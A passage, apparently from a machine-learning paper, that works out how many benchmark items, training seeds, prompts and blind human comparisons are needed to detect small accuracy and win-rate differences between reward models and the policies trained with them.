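| 10% | 7,840 | 1,960 | 1.6 points |
| 15% | 11,760 | 2,940 | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 15,680 | 3,920 | 2.3 points |

RewardBench has 2,985 items, enough to reliably detect accuracy differences of about two points but not one. This estimate accounts only for random variation in the test items. If accuracy also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a one-point difference would take 16 seeds per method even with unlimited items. With both sources of error, it would take about 24,000 items and 32 seeds per method, roughly twice what each source would require alone.

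Two points is a more realistic target. Reaching it would take about 6,000 items and eight seeds, which would raise the first row of the cost table from 108 to 288 GPU-hours. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 together have 4,850 items, so one more benchmark would be enough. A teacher could label thousands of extra test pairs cheaply, but accuracy on those pairs would only measure agreement with the teacher.

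The policies also need to be tested on more prompts. A study that treated the two results as independent would need about 4,000 prompts to detect a 2.4-point difference between win rates near 18%, and AlpacaEval has 805. Some of the prompts, such as mathematics problems and instructions with a word limit, should have answers that a program can check without a judge. Li and colleagues also found the least leakage on mathematical questions.

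People should also compare some of the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a second language-model judge preferred one kind of policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%, so the check could neither confirm nor contradict the main result. Detecting a 55% to 45% preference takes about 800 comparisons. At three minutes each, that is 40 hours for each pair of policies, so human evaluation would probably cover only RM-Distiller, the plain loss and perhaps SteerLM.
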